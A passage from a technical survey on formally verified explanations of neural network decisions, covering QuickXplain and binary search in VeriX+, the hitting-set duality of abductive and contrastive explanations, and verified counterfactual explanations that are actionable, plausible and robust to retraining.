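QuickXplain, which Junker published in 2004 for conflicting sets of constraints, is an alternative to binary search. It also starts by trying to free the first half of the list. If that fails, it tries to free the whole second half before splitting the first. If that works, it returns to the first half. If it can free neither half, it splits both and works through them in turn.

Because of this, binary search and QuickXplain can return different sets on the small network. For the input (1, 1, 1) and the unlucky order x₃, x₁, x₂, the first half is {x₃, x₁} and the second is {x₂}. Both methods first find that they can't free x₃ and x₁ together. Binary search then splits this pair, frees x₃, and has to keep x₁ and x₂, so it returns {x₁, x₂} after four calls. QuickXplain tries x₂ next and frees it. It then finds that it can't also free x₃ but can free x₁. A last check confirms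 that x₃ must stay, so it returns {x₃} after five calls.

QuickXplain found the smaller explanation because it moved x₂ ahead of x₃ in the order. Such a change can make an explanation smaller or larger, and it requires additional calls on second halves.

The number of calls depends mostly on how many features the explanation needs. For binary search, Wu and colleagues give the count kₘ for m features, all of them needed, as a recurrence:

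k₂ = 2, k₃ = 4, k₂ₘ = 2kₘ + 1, k₂ₘ₊₁ = kₘ₊₁ + kₘ + 1.

For large inputs this comes to between 1.5 and 1.7 calls per feature.

| Method | Calls if no feature is needed | Calls if all m features are needed | The same for 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | m | m | 784 and 784 |
| Binary search | 2 | kₘ | 2 and 1,295 |
| QuickXplain | ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 | 2(m − 1) | 10 and 1,566 |

Both faster methods therefore do worse than the simple one when nearly every feature matters. Wu and colleagues call the case where all features are needed the worst case, which is correct for binary search but not for QuickXplain. In the example above, QuickXplain used five calls for three features, while the formula gives four.

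### The VeriX+ experiments

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX and VeriX+ on the first 100 test images of MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). They set ε to 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other two, used Marabou as the verifier for both methods, and left out images for which no change within ε could alter the prediction. For each data set they trained a fully connected network (FC) and a convolutional one (CNN). The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the average time in seconds. Both VeriX+ columns use the new order.

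| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 px, 92 s | 179.5 px, 28 s | 179.0 px, 32 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 px, 439 s | 100.8 px, 42 s | 100.6 px, 47 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 px, 615 s | 333.6 px, 150 s | 333.4 px, 196 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 px, 1,898 s | 355.8 px, 251 s | 355.3 px, 330 s |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 px, 438 s | 465.8 px, 239 s | 465.7 px, 317 s |
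| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 px, 1,617 s | 553.5 px, 371 s | 552.8 px, 482 s |

The paper's two main results, a 38% reduction in explanation size on GTSRB-CNN and a 90% reduction in time on MNIST-CNN, have different causes. The smaller explanations come almost entirely from the new order. On MNIST, that order made explanations only about 4% to 5% smaller. Wu and colleagues suspect that the old explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they didn't compute the smallest ones to check.

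Binary search accounts for most of the time saved. On MNIST-CNN with the old order, ranking the rival classes cut the time from 439 seconds to 399, and binary search cut it further to 46. The new order reduced it only slightly more, to 42. Ranking mattered more on GTSRB-CNN, where it cut the time from 1,898 seconds to 1,313, and binary search then cut it to 394.

QuickXplain hardly improves on binary search when the order is good. In every row of the table, its explanations were less than one pixel shorter on average, and it took 12% to 33% longer. It helped more with the old order, shortening explanations on GTSRB-CNN from 569 pixels to 506.

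These networks are very small. The preprint *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists architectures with only 20 ReLU neurons each, and the GTSRB networks distinguish only the 10 most frequent of the 43 types of sign. The times therefore reflect the number of pixels and calls more than the difficulty of verifying a large network.

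Wu and colleagues found that QuickXplain with the new order made between 2.0 and 2.6 calls for each pixel in the explanation, depending on the network. A shorter explanation therefore needs fewer calls, which helps to explain why a better order also saves time. On CIFAR10-CNN, QuickXplain made 985 calls on average, hardly fewer than the 1,024 needed to test each pixel once, yet it took less than half as long as the one-by-one method with the same order. Its calls must have been faster on average, perhaps because counterexamples are easy to find when a large batch of pixels can vary.

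An earlier batch method by Izza and colleagues made 4,040 calls on GTSRB-CNN, compared with 559 for VeriX+. It restarts its search from the beginning each time it finds a feature that must stay fixed. An earlier version of QuickXplain by Huang and Marques-Silva also made more calls than VeriX+ (833) with the same feature order, because it retests single features that its earlier calls already showed can't be freed. The VeriX+ paper also compares running times with this version, but for two of the networks the times match the explanation sizes to the decimal. These times are probably copying errors, so the call counts are safer evidence.

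VeriX+ also worked on two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Its output is a number, so a set of pixels counts as sufficient if the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. With binary search and the new order, the average explanation shrank from 150 pixels to 91 and the time fell from 749 seconds to 378. The other transformer classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its average explanation fell from 20 words or word pieces to 15, but Wu and colleagues left out every review whose explanation contained 50 or more, so these averages don't cover the hard cases. On the reviews, binary search was faster with the old order, taking 31 seconds rather than 37.

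### Choosing an order without knowing the answer

Boumazouza and colleagues object that this approach is circular. A good order puts the unimportant features first, but the purpose of the explanation is to find out which features are unimportant.

The circularity doesn't affect the guarantee, because the verifier checks every step. Even a random order leads to a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A poor order only makes the explanation longer or slower to compute. VeriX and VeriX+ therefore choose the order using an estimate of importance that is quick to compute, and use the verifier for the proof.

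The heuristic that orders the features affects which explanation the user sees. Any abductive explanation can be produced by an order that tries to remove all the features outside it first. Always choosing the best order would therefore yield a smallest explanation in a single pass, but finding a smallest explanation is a much harder problem than finding a subset-minimal one. The proof shows that the chosen features are sufficient, but it gives no reason to prefer them to another sufficient set.

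The estimates vary in how well they work. Izza and colleagues' method uses a sensitivity order like that of VeriX. On the GTSRB and CIFAR-10 networks, its explanations were no shorter than those from Huang and Marques-Silva's QuickXplain when QuickXplain took the pixels in sequence. On CIFAR10-CNN they were longer, at 609 pixels compared with 558. The two methods also search differently, so the order may not be the only cause. With the VeriX+ order, the same version of QuickXplain gave explanations of 489 pixels.

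Both estimates are limited because they vary only one feature at a time. At (1, 1, 1), where f is 1.5, setting any single feature of the small network to 0 lowers f to 0.5. The sensitivity scores are therefore all equal, and so are the lower limits that VeriX+ would compute if each feature could range from 0 to 1. Neither score shows that x₃ is sufficient alone while x₁ and x₂ are sufficient only together. QuickXplain can correct some bad choices because it tests groups and changes the order as it goes. Boumazouza and colleagues' own method, FAME, uses linear bounds to free many features at once, so it doesn't have to choose an order.

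## Contrastive explanations, and finding the smallest or all explanations

The deletion algorithm also finds contrastive explanations if it works in the opposite direction, starting with free features and trying to fix them again:

1. Ask the verifier for a counterexample with every feature free.
2. Collect the features whose values in the counterexample differ from the explained input, and fix all the others.
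3. Fix one of the collected features too, and ask the verifier whether the features that remain free can still change the prediction. If they can, leave it fixed. If they can't, free it again, this time for good.
4. Repeat step 3 for each collected feature, then return the features that are still free.

For the small network at the input (1, 1, 1), which has class 1, the verifier might return (0, 0, 0), which differs in all three features and where f is −0.5. With x₁ fixed at 1, (1, 0, 0) is still a counterexample, so x₁ stays fixed. If x₂ were also fixed at 1, f would be at least 0.5 whatever x₃ is, so x₂ has to stay free. Fixing x₃ instead of x₂ fails in the same way. The resulting contrastive explanation is {x₂, x₃}.

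One pass is again enough. If the algorithm can't fix a feature early on, it can't fix it later either, because fewer features are then free to change the class. New counterexamples can also save calls to the verifier, because the algorithm can immediately fix every free feature that has its original value in the counterexample.

In the worst case this still takes about one call per feature, but a solver can manage with far fewer if it chooses the free features itself. Give each feature a yes-or-no variable dᵢ, and add to the constraints for the network and the changed class

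dᵢ = 0 → xᵢ = vᵢ for every i

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ ≤ k.

A solution is an input that differs from v in at most k features and has a different class. A binary search for the smallest k with a solution therefore finds a smallest contrastive explanation, and for 784 pixels it takes about ten calls. In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues note that a logarithmic number of calls is enough for one contrastive explanation, whereas every known algorithm for an abductive one needs at least a linear number in the worst case. The difference arises because a solver can check in one call whether some set of features and some input flip the class, but an abductive explanation requires a set of features that works for all inputs.

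Making fewer calls doesn't necessarily save time, though. In the query with the dᵢ variables, any feature might vary, so few neurons are stable and the query is harder to solve than one with only one or two free features, which is usually easy.

### Each kind of explanation hits the other

In the examples so far, every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. The general rule is stronger. The abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. (A hitting set of a collection shares at least one element with every set in it.)

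The proof uses the fact from the first section that a set S is sufficient exactly when letting everything outside S vary cannot change the prediction.

If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then all of Y lies outside S, so freeing the features outside S can change the prediction and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, freeing the features outside S can change the prediction. We can remove features from that outside set until removing any other would leave a set that can't change the prediction. The remaining features form a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets, which proves the first half.

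For the second half, suppose Y shares no features with an abductive explanation S. Then S stays fixed when Y varies, so the prediction cannot change. Conversely, if varying Y cannot change the prediction, the features outside Y form a sufficient set, which contains an abductive explanation that shares no features with Y. So the sets that can change the prediction are exactly the hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and the minimal ones are the contrastive explanations.

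Nothing in this argument depends on the network or on whether its features are discrete. It only requires both kinds of explanation to refer to the same region of allowed inputs. The small network confirms it at three inputs:

| Input | Class | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | {x₂, x₃} | {x₂}, {x₃} |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} |
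| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |

In the last row, {x₃} alone hits both contrastive explanations. Without x₃, x₁ is needed to hit one and x₂ to hit the other. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) reports the same four sets for a classifier made of three if-then rules, so the pattern isn't specific to neurons.

Two consequences are useful in practice. If changing a single feature can flip the class, that feature belongs to every abductive explanation, because an abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and this one has only one. Marques-Silva also points out that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. If a feature i is removed from an abductive explanation, the remaining features no longer hit some contrastive explanation,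 which must therefore contain i.

The duality doesn't carry over directly to questions about one particular alternative, such as why an image is a 7 and not a 1. An algorithm can still find a minimal set of features that, when freed, allows the class "1". It starts with every feature free and fixes each one that can be fixed while that class remains possible. But such sets are dual to the minimal sets of features that rule out a 1 when fixed, and ruling out a 1 is a weaker condition than guaranteeing a 7.

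### Contradictions and repairs

Ignatiev and colleagues proved the duality by translating it into an older result about contradictory constraints. When every feature is fixed, the constraints on a counterexample contradict one another. In the translation, the statements "xᵢ = vᵢ" can be removed, but all other constraints must stay. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a minimal set of removable statements that contradicts the constraints that must stay. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a minimal set of removable statements whose removal ends the contradiction. An MUS is an abductive explanation, and an MCS is a contrastive one.

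At (1, 0, 0), the negotiable statements are x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. The last two together contradict the requirement that f be above 0, so they form the only MUS. Dropping either of them removes the contradiction, so each is an MCS.

The theorem that MUSes and MCSes are minimal hitting sets of each other goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. Reiter considered machines whose observed behavior contradicts the assumption that every component works. A minimal set of components that can't all be working corresponds to an abductive explanation, and a minimal set whose failure would account for the observation corresponds to a contrastive one. Researchers could therefore reuse decades of algorithms for diagnosis and for contradictory constraints with few changes.

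### A loop that finds a smallest explanation

A smallest abductive explanation is a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations. Collecting them all first could take exponentially long, but usually a few are enough. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues adapted a loop that gathers them only as needed:

1. Start with an empty collection H.
2. Find a smallest set S that hits every set in H.
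3. Ask the verifier whether S is sufficient. If it is, return S.
4. Otherwise take the counterexample, add to H the set of features whose values it changes, and go back to step 2.

At (1, 0, 0), H starts empty, so the smallest hitting set is the empty set. With every feature free, the verifier might return (1, 1, 0), which changes only x₂, so the loop adds {x₂} to H. The smallest hitting set is now {x₂}. With x₂ fixed, the verifier might return (1, 0, 1), so the loop adds {x₃}. S must now be {x₂, x₃} to hit both sets. The verifier proves that this set is sufficient, and the loop stops after three calls.

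The answer is a smallest explanation because changing the features in any set in H can change the prediction, so every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each set in H. A smallest hitting set of H is therefore never larger than a smallest abductive explanation, and if it is sufficient, the two are the same size. The loop ends because each new set in H shares no features with the S that just failed, so that S is never chosen again.

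Counterexamples that change more features can slow the loop down. If the verifier had first returned (0, 1, 1), which changes all three features, the loop would have added {x₁, x₂, x₃}, which rules out only the empty set, whereas {x₂} rules out the four of the eight candidates that lack x₂. Shrinking each counterexample to a contrastive explanation before adding it can therefore be worthwhile, although it requires extra verifier calls.

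Step 2 is NP-hard. Ignatiev and colleagues solved it with a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver, a kind of SAT solver that satisfies as many optional constraints as it can.

### What the smallest explanations gain and cost

In the 2018 experiments, the search for smallest explanations finished on nine data sets and ran out of time on three. On the nine, the smallest explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58.2% for the subset-minimal ones, a difference of between five and six percentage points. The subset-minimal average over all twelve data sets was 60.5%.

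On those nine data sets, the average time per explanation with the MILP solver rose by a factor of 2 to 48. For "hepatitis", where the smallest explanations saved the most features, it rose from 0.06 seconds to 2.89. For "cleve", the slowest case rose from 0.6 seconds to 39. On MNIST images, no solver found a single smallest explanation within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage of smallest explanations questionable, and their doubt seems justified for networks with more than a few dozen inputs. Finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than those in NP.

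### Bounding the smallest size

A user who can't afford the smallest explanation may still want to know how far from it a given one is. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, compute a lower limit from the smallest contrastive explanations alone. They first test each feature by itself. Each one that can flip the class belongs to every abductive explanation. They then test pairs of the remaining features. Every abductive explanation needs at least one member of each pair that can flip the class, so they draw these pairs as the edges of a graph and look for a minimum vertex cover, a smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. This gives

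(single features that flip the class) + (size of the minimum vertex cover) ≤ (size of a smallest abductive explanation).

The two numbers can be added because the pairs contain none of the single features. Meanwhile, a second thread runs the deletion algorithm, and the size of the explanation it finds is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. If that explanation has 7 features and the lower limit is 5, it is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest.

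At (0, 0, 0), the small network's flipping sets are the single feature {x₃} and the pair {x₁, x₂}. The lower limit on the size of an abductive explanation is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, and both abductive explanations have that size. At (1, 1, 1), the only flipping sets are the pairs {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. The node x₃ covers both edges, so the limit is 1. If the deletion algorithm has returned {x₁, x₂}, the user knows that this explanation is at most twice the smallest size.

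The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but each query is easy because all but two pixels are fixed. The two threads also share results, so the deletion algorithm can skip any feature already known to flip the class on its own. Bassan and Katz tried their tool on networks that classify digits and clothing, and report that it often ran 40% faster than existing tools. They also found that single features and pairs were enough for good approximations.

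That finding depends on how easily the network's prediction can be changed. For example, suppose a neuron has 20 inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs class 1 if their sum exceeds 9.5. When all the inputs are 1, any ten of them form an abductive explanation, but at least eleven must be free to vary before the class can flip. No single feature or pair is a contrastive explanation, so the lower bound on the size of the smallest abductive explanation is 0, while the true size is 10. Bassan and Katz cite one-pixel attacks, in which changing a single pixel fools an image classifier, as evidence that small contrastive explanations are common. They should be much rarer when the perturbation radius is small or the network was trained for robustness.

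Bassan and Katz also suggest grouping related features into bundles, and fixing or freeing each bundle as a whole. This shortens both the search and the explanation. The guarantee still holds, though individual features in a bundle may be unnecessary.

### Listing every explanation

Someone who doesn't find an explanation helpful may ask for another. Listing contrastive explanations is simple in principle. After finding one, the algorithm adds a constraint that at least one of that explanation's features must stay fixed, then searches again until it finds no more. There is no known direct method of this kind for abductive explanations. One could list all the contrastive explanations and then compute their minimal hitting sets, but if there are too many to list, the user never sees an abductive explanation.

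The usual algorithm collects abductive and contrastive explanations together. A SAT solver uses one true-or-false variable per feature to propose which features are fixed and which are free, avoiding any split that earlier results rule out. The verifier then checks whether changing the free features can change the prediction. If it can, the algorithm shrinks the free set to a contrastive explanation and requires later proposals to fix at least one of that explanation's features. If it can't, the algorithm shrinks the fixed set to an abductive explanation and requires later proposals to free at least one of that explanation's features.

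At (1, 0, 0), suppose the SAT solver first proposes to free every feature. The prediction can change, and shrinking the free set might give {x₂}, so x₂ must be fixed in later proposals. The solver next frees x₁ and x₃, which gives {x₃}, so x₃ must be fixed too. It then frees only x₁. The prediction can't change, and the fixed features {x₂, x₃} are already an abductive explanation, so later proposals must free at least one of them. This contradicts the two earlier requirements, so no proposals remain and the list is complete.

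Every round yields a new explanation except the last, so the number of rounds is one more than the total number of explanations, which can be very large. The earlier function "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or …", with 20 pairs and every input set to 1, has 20 abductive explanations, because any one pair guarantees the class. It has 2²⁰ contrastive explanations, more than a million, because flipping the class requires changing at least one member of every pair. Swapping "and" and "or" in the function swaps the two counts. The neuron with 20 inputs has 184,756 abductive explanations and 167,960 contrastive ones, even though it is easy to find one of either kind.

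Listing every explanation can be practical for real classifiers. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues did so for every row of six tabular data sets, using ensembles of small decision trees, not neural networks. On loan data from Lending Club, the average row had about two abductive and two contrastive explanations, and listing them took 0.1 seconds. On German credit data, the average row had 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations, and listing them took 748 solver calls and 17 seconds. Contrastive explanations were short, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features depending on the data set.

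Even an incomplete list of contrastive explanations can expose a flaw. Ignatiev and colleagues trained another tree ensemble to distinguish real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones, and listed contrastive explanations in order of size. Many of the one-pixel explanations lay at the edge of the image, far from any digit. The image generator tended to leave a few gray pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use them to tell the two kinds of image apart.

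### Networks that act over several steps

A network that steers a robot makes a series of decisions, each of which affects its next input. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extend both kinds of explanation to such a series. A feature is now one input value at one step. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees every action in the series, given the rules for how one state follows from another. These rules can make an explanation much shorter. For instance, if the target never moves, fixing its position at the first step also fixes it at every later step.

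A sequence of k steps can be explained directly by chaining k copies of the network into one large network, but the queries soon become too hard to solve. Explaining each step separately is fast and still gives a sufficient set, but it includes unnecessary features because it ignores the rules that link the steps. An incremental method runs the deletion algorithm on the first step with the features of all later steps fixed, then repeats this for each later step in turn. Each query needs only one copy of the network, because the features already fixed guarantee the earlier actions.

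To find smallest explanations, Bassan and colleagues use the duality. They list the contrastive explanations of each step on its own, then work backward to check whether the preceding steps allow the change. Some changes are possible by themselves. Others also require changes at earlier steps, so they add those features to the explanation. They discard changes that can never occur under the rules. A MaxSAT solver then computes a smallest hitting set of the remaining contrastive explanations.

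They tested the methods on GridWorld, where an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, and on TurtleBot, a robot that navigates with distance sensors. The networks had two layers of 8 neurons and 8 inputs per step for GridWorld, and two layers of 32 neurons and 9 inputs per step for TurtleBot. The 1,578 series had up to 14 steps, and the time limit was three hours per step. The table shows the results for smallest explanations, and its averages cover only the solved cases.

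| Method | GridWorld: solved, time, features | TurtleBot: solved, time, features |
|---|---|---|
| Chained copies | 29.8%, 405 s, 14 | 27.1%, 2,228 s, 6 |
| Each step separately (not guaranteed smallest) | 98.3%, 4 s, 35 | 100%, 77 s, 17 |
| Incremental | 17.9%, 1,396 s, 7 | 28.8%, 637 s, 6 |
| Backward search and hitting set | 99.7%, 39 s, 7 | 96.8%, 267 s, 5 |

The backward search solved over three times as many cases as the other two methods that guarantee a smallest explanation. In one GridWorld series, fixing five of the 64 input values across all eight steps was enough. These five values were part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

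In the table, the chained copies gave explanations of up to 32 features on GridWorld, while the backward search, which solved nearly every case, never returned more than 16. This is odd because both methods guarantee a smallest explanation, so they must agree on its size whenever both succeed. The percentages of solved cases are therefore better evidence than the sizes.

For subset-minimal explanations, the incremental method did much better on GridWorld, where it took about a second on average, compared with 304 seconds for the chained copies, and its explanations had 18 features instead of 33. The gain was small on TurtleBot, where it took 764 seconds compared with 1,084, and explanations from both methods averaged 6 features.

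A complete list of contrastive explanations also makes it easy to check explanations produced by other methods, because a set of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Bassan and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to select sets of features the same size as the explanations from their own method. Between 2% and 23% of these sets were sufficient for single decisions, depending on the method and the task, and at most 2.1% were sufficient for series of two or more steps.

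## Concrete changes that provably flip the decision

A contrastive explanation can tell the loan applicant that a different income would have brought approval, but not which income. A counterfactual explanation supplies the values. It is a complete input w with a different class, and the nearest one solves

minimize d(v, w) subject to w ∈ D and κ(w) ≠ c,

where d is a distance between inputs. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as advice for people affected by automated decisions.

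The advice depends on d. The small network from earlier has h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and f = h + x₃ − 0.5. At the input (1, 0, 0), x₁ is already at its maximum and lowering it never raises f, so only x₂ and x₃ can help. Raising them to a and b gives f = a + b − 0.5, so the class flips once a + b exceeds 0.5.

| Distance | Nearest change |
|---|---|
| Number of features changed (L₀) | x₂ alone or x₃ alone, to any value above 0.5 |
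| Total change (L₁) | x₂ and x₃ together rise by just over 0.5, in any split |
| Largest single change (L∞) | x₂ and x₃ each rise to just over 0.25 |

So one distance leads to a large change in one feature and another to smaller changes in two, while the two options are equally good by total change. Units also matter. If a unit of x₂ counted double in the total, the nearest change would involve x₃ alone. Researchers often divide each difference by the feature's range or typical spread, but this convention doesn't follow from the network itself.

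Strictly speaking, the table's last two rows have no nearest point, because f = 0 still belongs to class 0, so solvers require f to exceed a small margin.

### Exact search and gradient search

The MILP query for a counterexample already requires a different class, so we can find the nearest counterexample by freeing every feature and minimizing the distance. To measure distance as total change, we add a variable tᵢ for each feature, with tᵢ ≥ wᵢ − vᵢ and tᵢ ≥ vᵢ − wᵢ, and minimize the sum of the tᵢ.

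A binary search can also find the minimum distance, using a verifier to check at each step whether any input within radius r has another class. If distance is the largest change to any single feature, the small network has such an input at r = 0.5, none at 0.25, and one at 0.375, and further halving converges to 0.25 from above. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) runs this search with an SMT solver. The search returns both a counterfactual and a radius within which none exists.

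In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues start with a tiny search radius, double it until a counterfactual appears, then halve the last interval. A small radius leaves fewer unstable neurons. On networks with two layers of 10 neurons, their MILP methods found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, a popular heuristic method, and did so faster. DiCE scaled better to larger networks, where rounding errors sometimes made the MILP solver miss the nearest counterfactual or return no answer.

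Gradient methods minimize a weighted sum of the distance and a penalty for the wrong class by following the slope from a starting point, and they can stop too early. At (1, 0, 0), the hidden neuron's weighted sum is 0, and software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0. A gradient search from there would therefore change only x₃. If x₃ weren't allowed to change, the search would have no slope to follow, even though raising x₂ above 0.5 flips the class.

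*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how far a gradient attack's results are from the smallest change that flips a network's decision. For each of ten MNIST digits, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons classify it as each of the nine other digits. A gradient attack gave an initial upper bound on the distance, and Reluplex then narrowed it down. When distance was measured as the largest change to any one pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches, and the proven minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's result. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. Gradient descent could reach the true minimum if it started with a small step toward it, but random first steps hardly helped.

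By 2026 the heuristics had improved, but proofs still took a lot of computation. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present *DASH*, a heuristic that follows many candidate points at once, and test it on tabular data with networks of 2 to 32 layers. Exact solvers with a time limit proved the minimum in 3,448 of 9,000 cases. DASH came within 1% of the minimum in 82.7% of those, and its median running time over all the cases was 0.06 seconds. The cases that a solver can finish are probably easier, so DASH may do worse on the rest.

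Running the network once is enough to check that a counterfactual flips the decision. An exact solver is useful because it can prove that no closer counterfactual exists or, when the user allows few changes, that there is none at all.

### Changes that a person could make

The nearest counterfactual may require someone to become younger. Actionability constraints rule this out by restricting w. They require wᵢ = vᵢ for a feature that can't change and wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for one that can only increase, such as age. Constraints can also link features. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a doctoral degree should add at least four years to a person's age. For a category such as type of employment, the encoding uses one yes-or-no variable per option and requires these variables to add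 up to 1. A MILP solver takes all these constraints directly and still proves that its counterfactual is the nearest one that satisfies them.

Plausibility is harder to express. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data, and the nearest one often doesn't, because it lies just across the decision boundary, as an adversarial example does. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search with conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of classes. This method scores the network's errors on held-out examples and chooses a threshold so that the set contains the true class with, say, 90% probability. CONFEX accepts a counterfactual only if its set contains the desired class and no other.

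With one threshold for the whole input space, the solver could still pick points far from any data, because the 90% figure applies to inputs that resemble the held-out examples and nothing restricts the solver to such inputs. Bilkhoo and colleagues divide the space into boxes, compute a threshold for each box from the examples inside it, and reject points too far from the middle of their box. This rule can also be encoded as a MILP.

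Bilkhoo and colleagues compared CONFEX with a plain minimum-distance MILP search. For neural networks trained on California housing data, the average distance rose from 0.02 with the plain search to 0.21 with CONFEX, and a plausibility score based on how isolated a point is rose from 0.38 to 0.72. On German credit data, the distance rose from 1.69 to 2.58 and the score from 0.50 to 1.00. The comparison favors CONFEX somewhat, because they report the box size that gave the best plausibility. The guarantee is statistical. It holds on average over the inputs in a box, so it doesn't prove that a particular counterfactual truly belongs to the desired class.

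On the German credit data, the results of Wachter and colleagues' gradient method had an average distance of 0.40, far below the supposed minimum of 1.69. Bilkhoo and colleagues point out that only 84% of these results had the desired class. That can hardly explain the whole difference, since the valid 84% should also lie at or beyond the minimum. The gradient method may also have returned impossible categories, such as being 30% employed, which the MILP constraints exclude.

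### Changes that survive retraining

An applicant may need a year to raise her income, and by then the bank may have retrained its network. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail after retraining because it lies so close to the decision boundary.

One remedy is to require that w receive the new class from every network whose weights and constants differ from the current ones by at most δ. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replace each weight with an interval and compute the range of the output. If the whole range lies on the desired side, no permitted change can invalidate w.

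In the small network, raising x₂ alone and raising x₃ alone are equally good under total change. Now let each of its weights and constants move by up to 0.05. If only x₃ rises, the hidden neuron may output 0, so the lowest possible output is

f = 0.95x₃ − 0.55,

which is positive once x₃ exceeds about 0.58. If only x₂ rises, the errors of both layers accumulate, and the lowest possible output is

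f = 0.95(0.95 + 0.95x₂ − 1.05) − 0.55,

which is positive only once x₂ exceeds about 0.71. The tie is broken, and the safer advice is to change x₃.

To find the nearest counterfactual of this kind, Jiang and colleagues alternate between two MILP problems. The first finds the nearest w that has the desired class under every network on a list, which at first contains only the current network. The second finds the permitted network that is worst for this w. If that network does not give w the desired class, they add it to the list and repeat both steps. For plausibility, w must also lie between the original input and nearby training examples that pass the interval test themselves.

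However, real retraining doesn't stay within δ. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested six robust counterfactual methods and two ordinary ones on four tabular data sets, with eight kinds of model change. Small random changes to the weights altered 0.95% of the network's predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled data set altered 4.9%. On breast cancer data, the counterfactuals from one method with a probabilistic certificate for small weight changes remained valid after 94% of such changes, but after only 11% of retrainings from a new random start.

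RNCE, which uses weight intervals to certify its counterfactuals, did much better. Its counterfactuals remained valid for at least 95% of the changed networks in every test. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that the certificate doesn't explain this success, and that another way of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. Greater robustness also meant larger changes to the input, and no method produced both the closest and the most robust counterfactuals on any data set.

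### A new class guaranteed over a region

Even if the network stays the same, a person who follows the advice rarely ends up exactly at w. Her savings or job may have changed by the time her income reaches the target. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, the 2026 paper with the formula behind the small network, Ignatiev and colleagues ask which other changes would leave the new class the same.

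For the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds in which A is true. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and the closest ones with another class are those that differ from v in the fewest features. A closest-world counterfactual lists all of these inputs, joined by "or". For example, if each feature is 0 or 1 and v is (1, 0, 0), the closest inputs with another class are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which gives "if x₂ or x₃ were 1, the class would be 1".

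Such lists can be very long or even infinite. If x₂ can take any value between 0 and 1, for example, every value above 0.5 is another closest world. Ignatiev and colleagues computed the lists only for tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each feature into finitely many intervals. Even so, 428 of 3,755 searches reached the five-minute limit, and one completed search listed 17,697 worlds.

Their alternative is a conjunctive counterfactual. It has three parts: a set Y of features to change, an input w that supplies their new values, called the witness, and a set T of features to keep as they are, called the support. Together they guarantee a new class q:

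∀x ∈ D: [xᵢ = wᵢ for every i in Y, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in T] → κ(x) = q.

For (1, 0, 0), one conjunctive counterfactual is to raise x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, which gives class 1 for any value of x₃. Another is to raise x₃ to 1, which gives class 1 for any values of x₁ and x₂, so its support is empty.

The minimal sets Y are exactly the contrastive explanations, and the algorithm reuses the methods for both kinds of explanation:

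1. Find a contrastive explanation Y for v, and keep the counterexample w that changes its features.
2. Find an abductive explanation for w, which now has class q, by fixing all its features and trying to free those outside Y.
3. Return Y, w and the features outside Y that stayed fixed, which form T.

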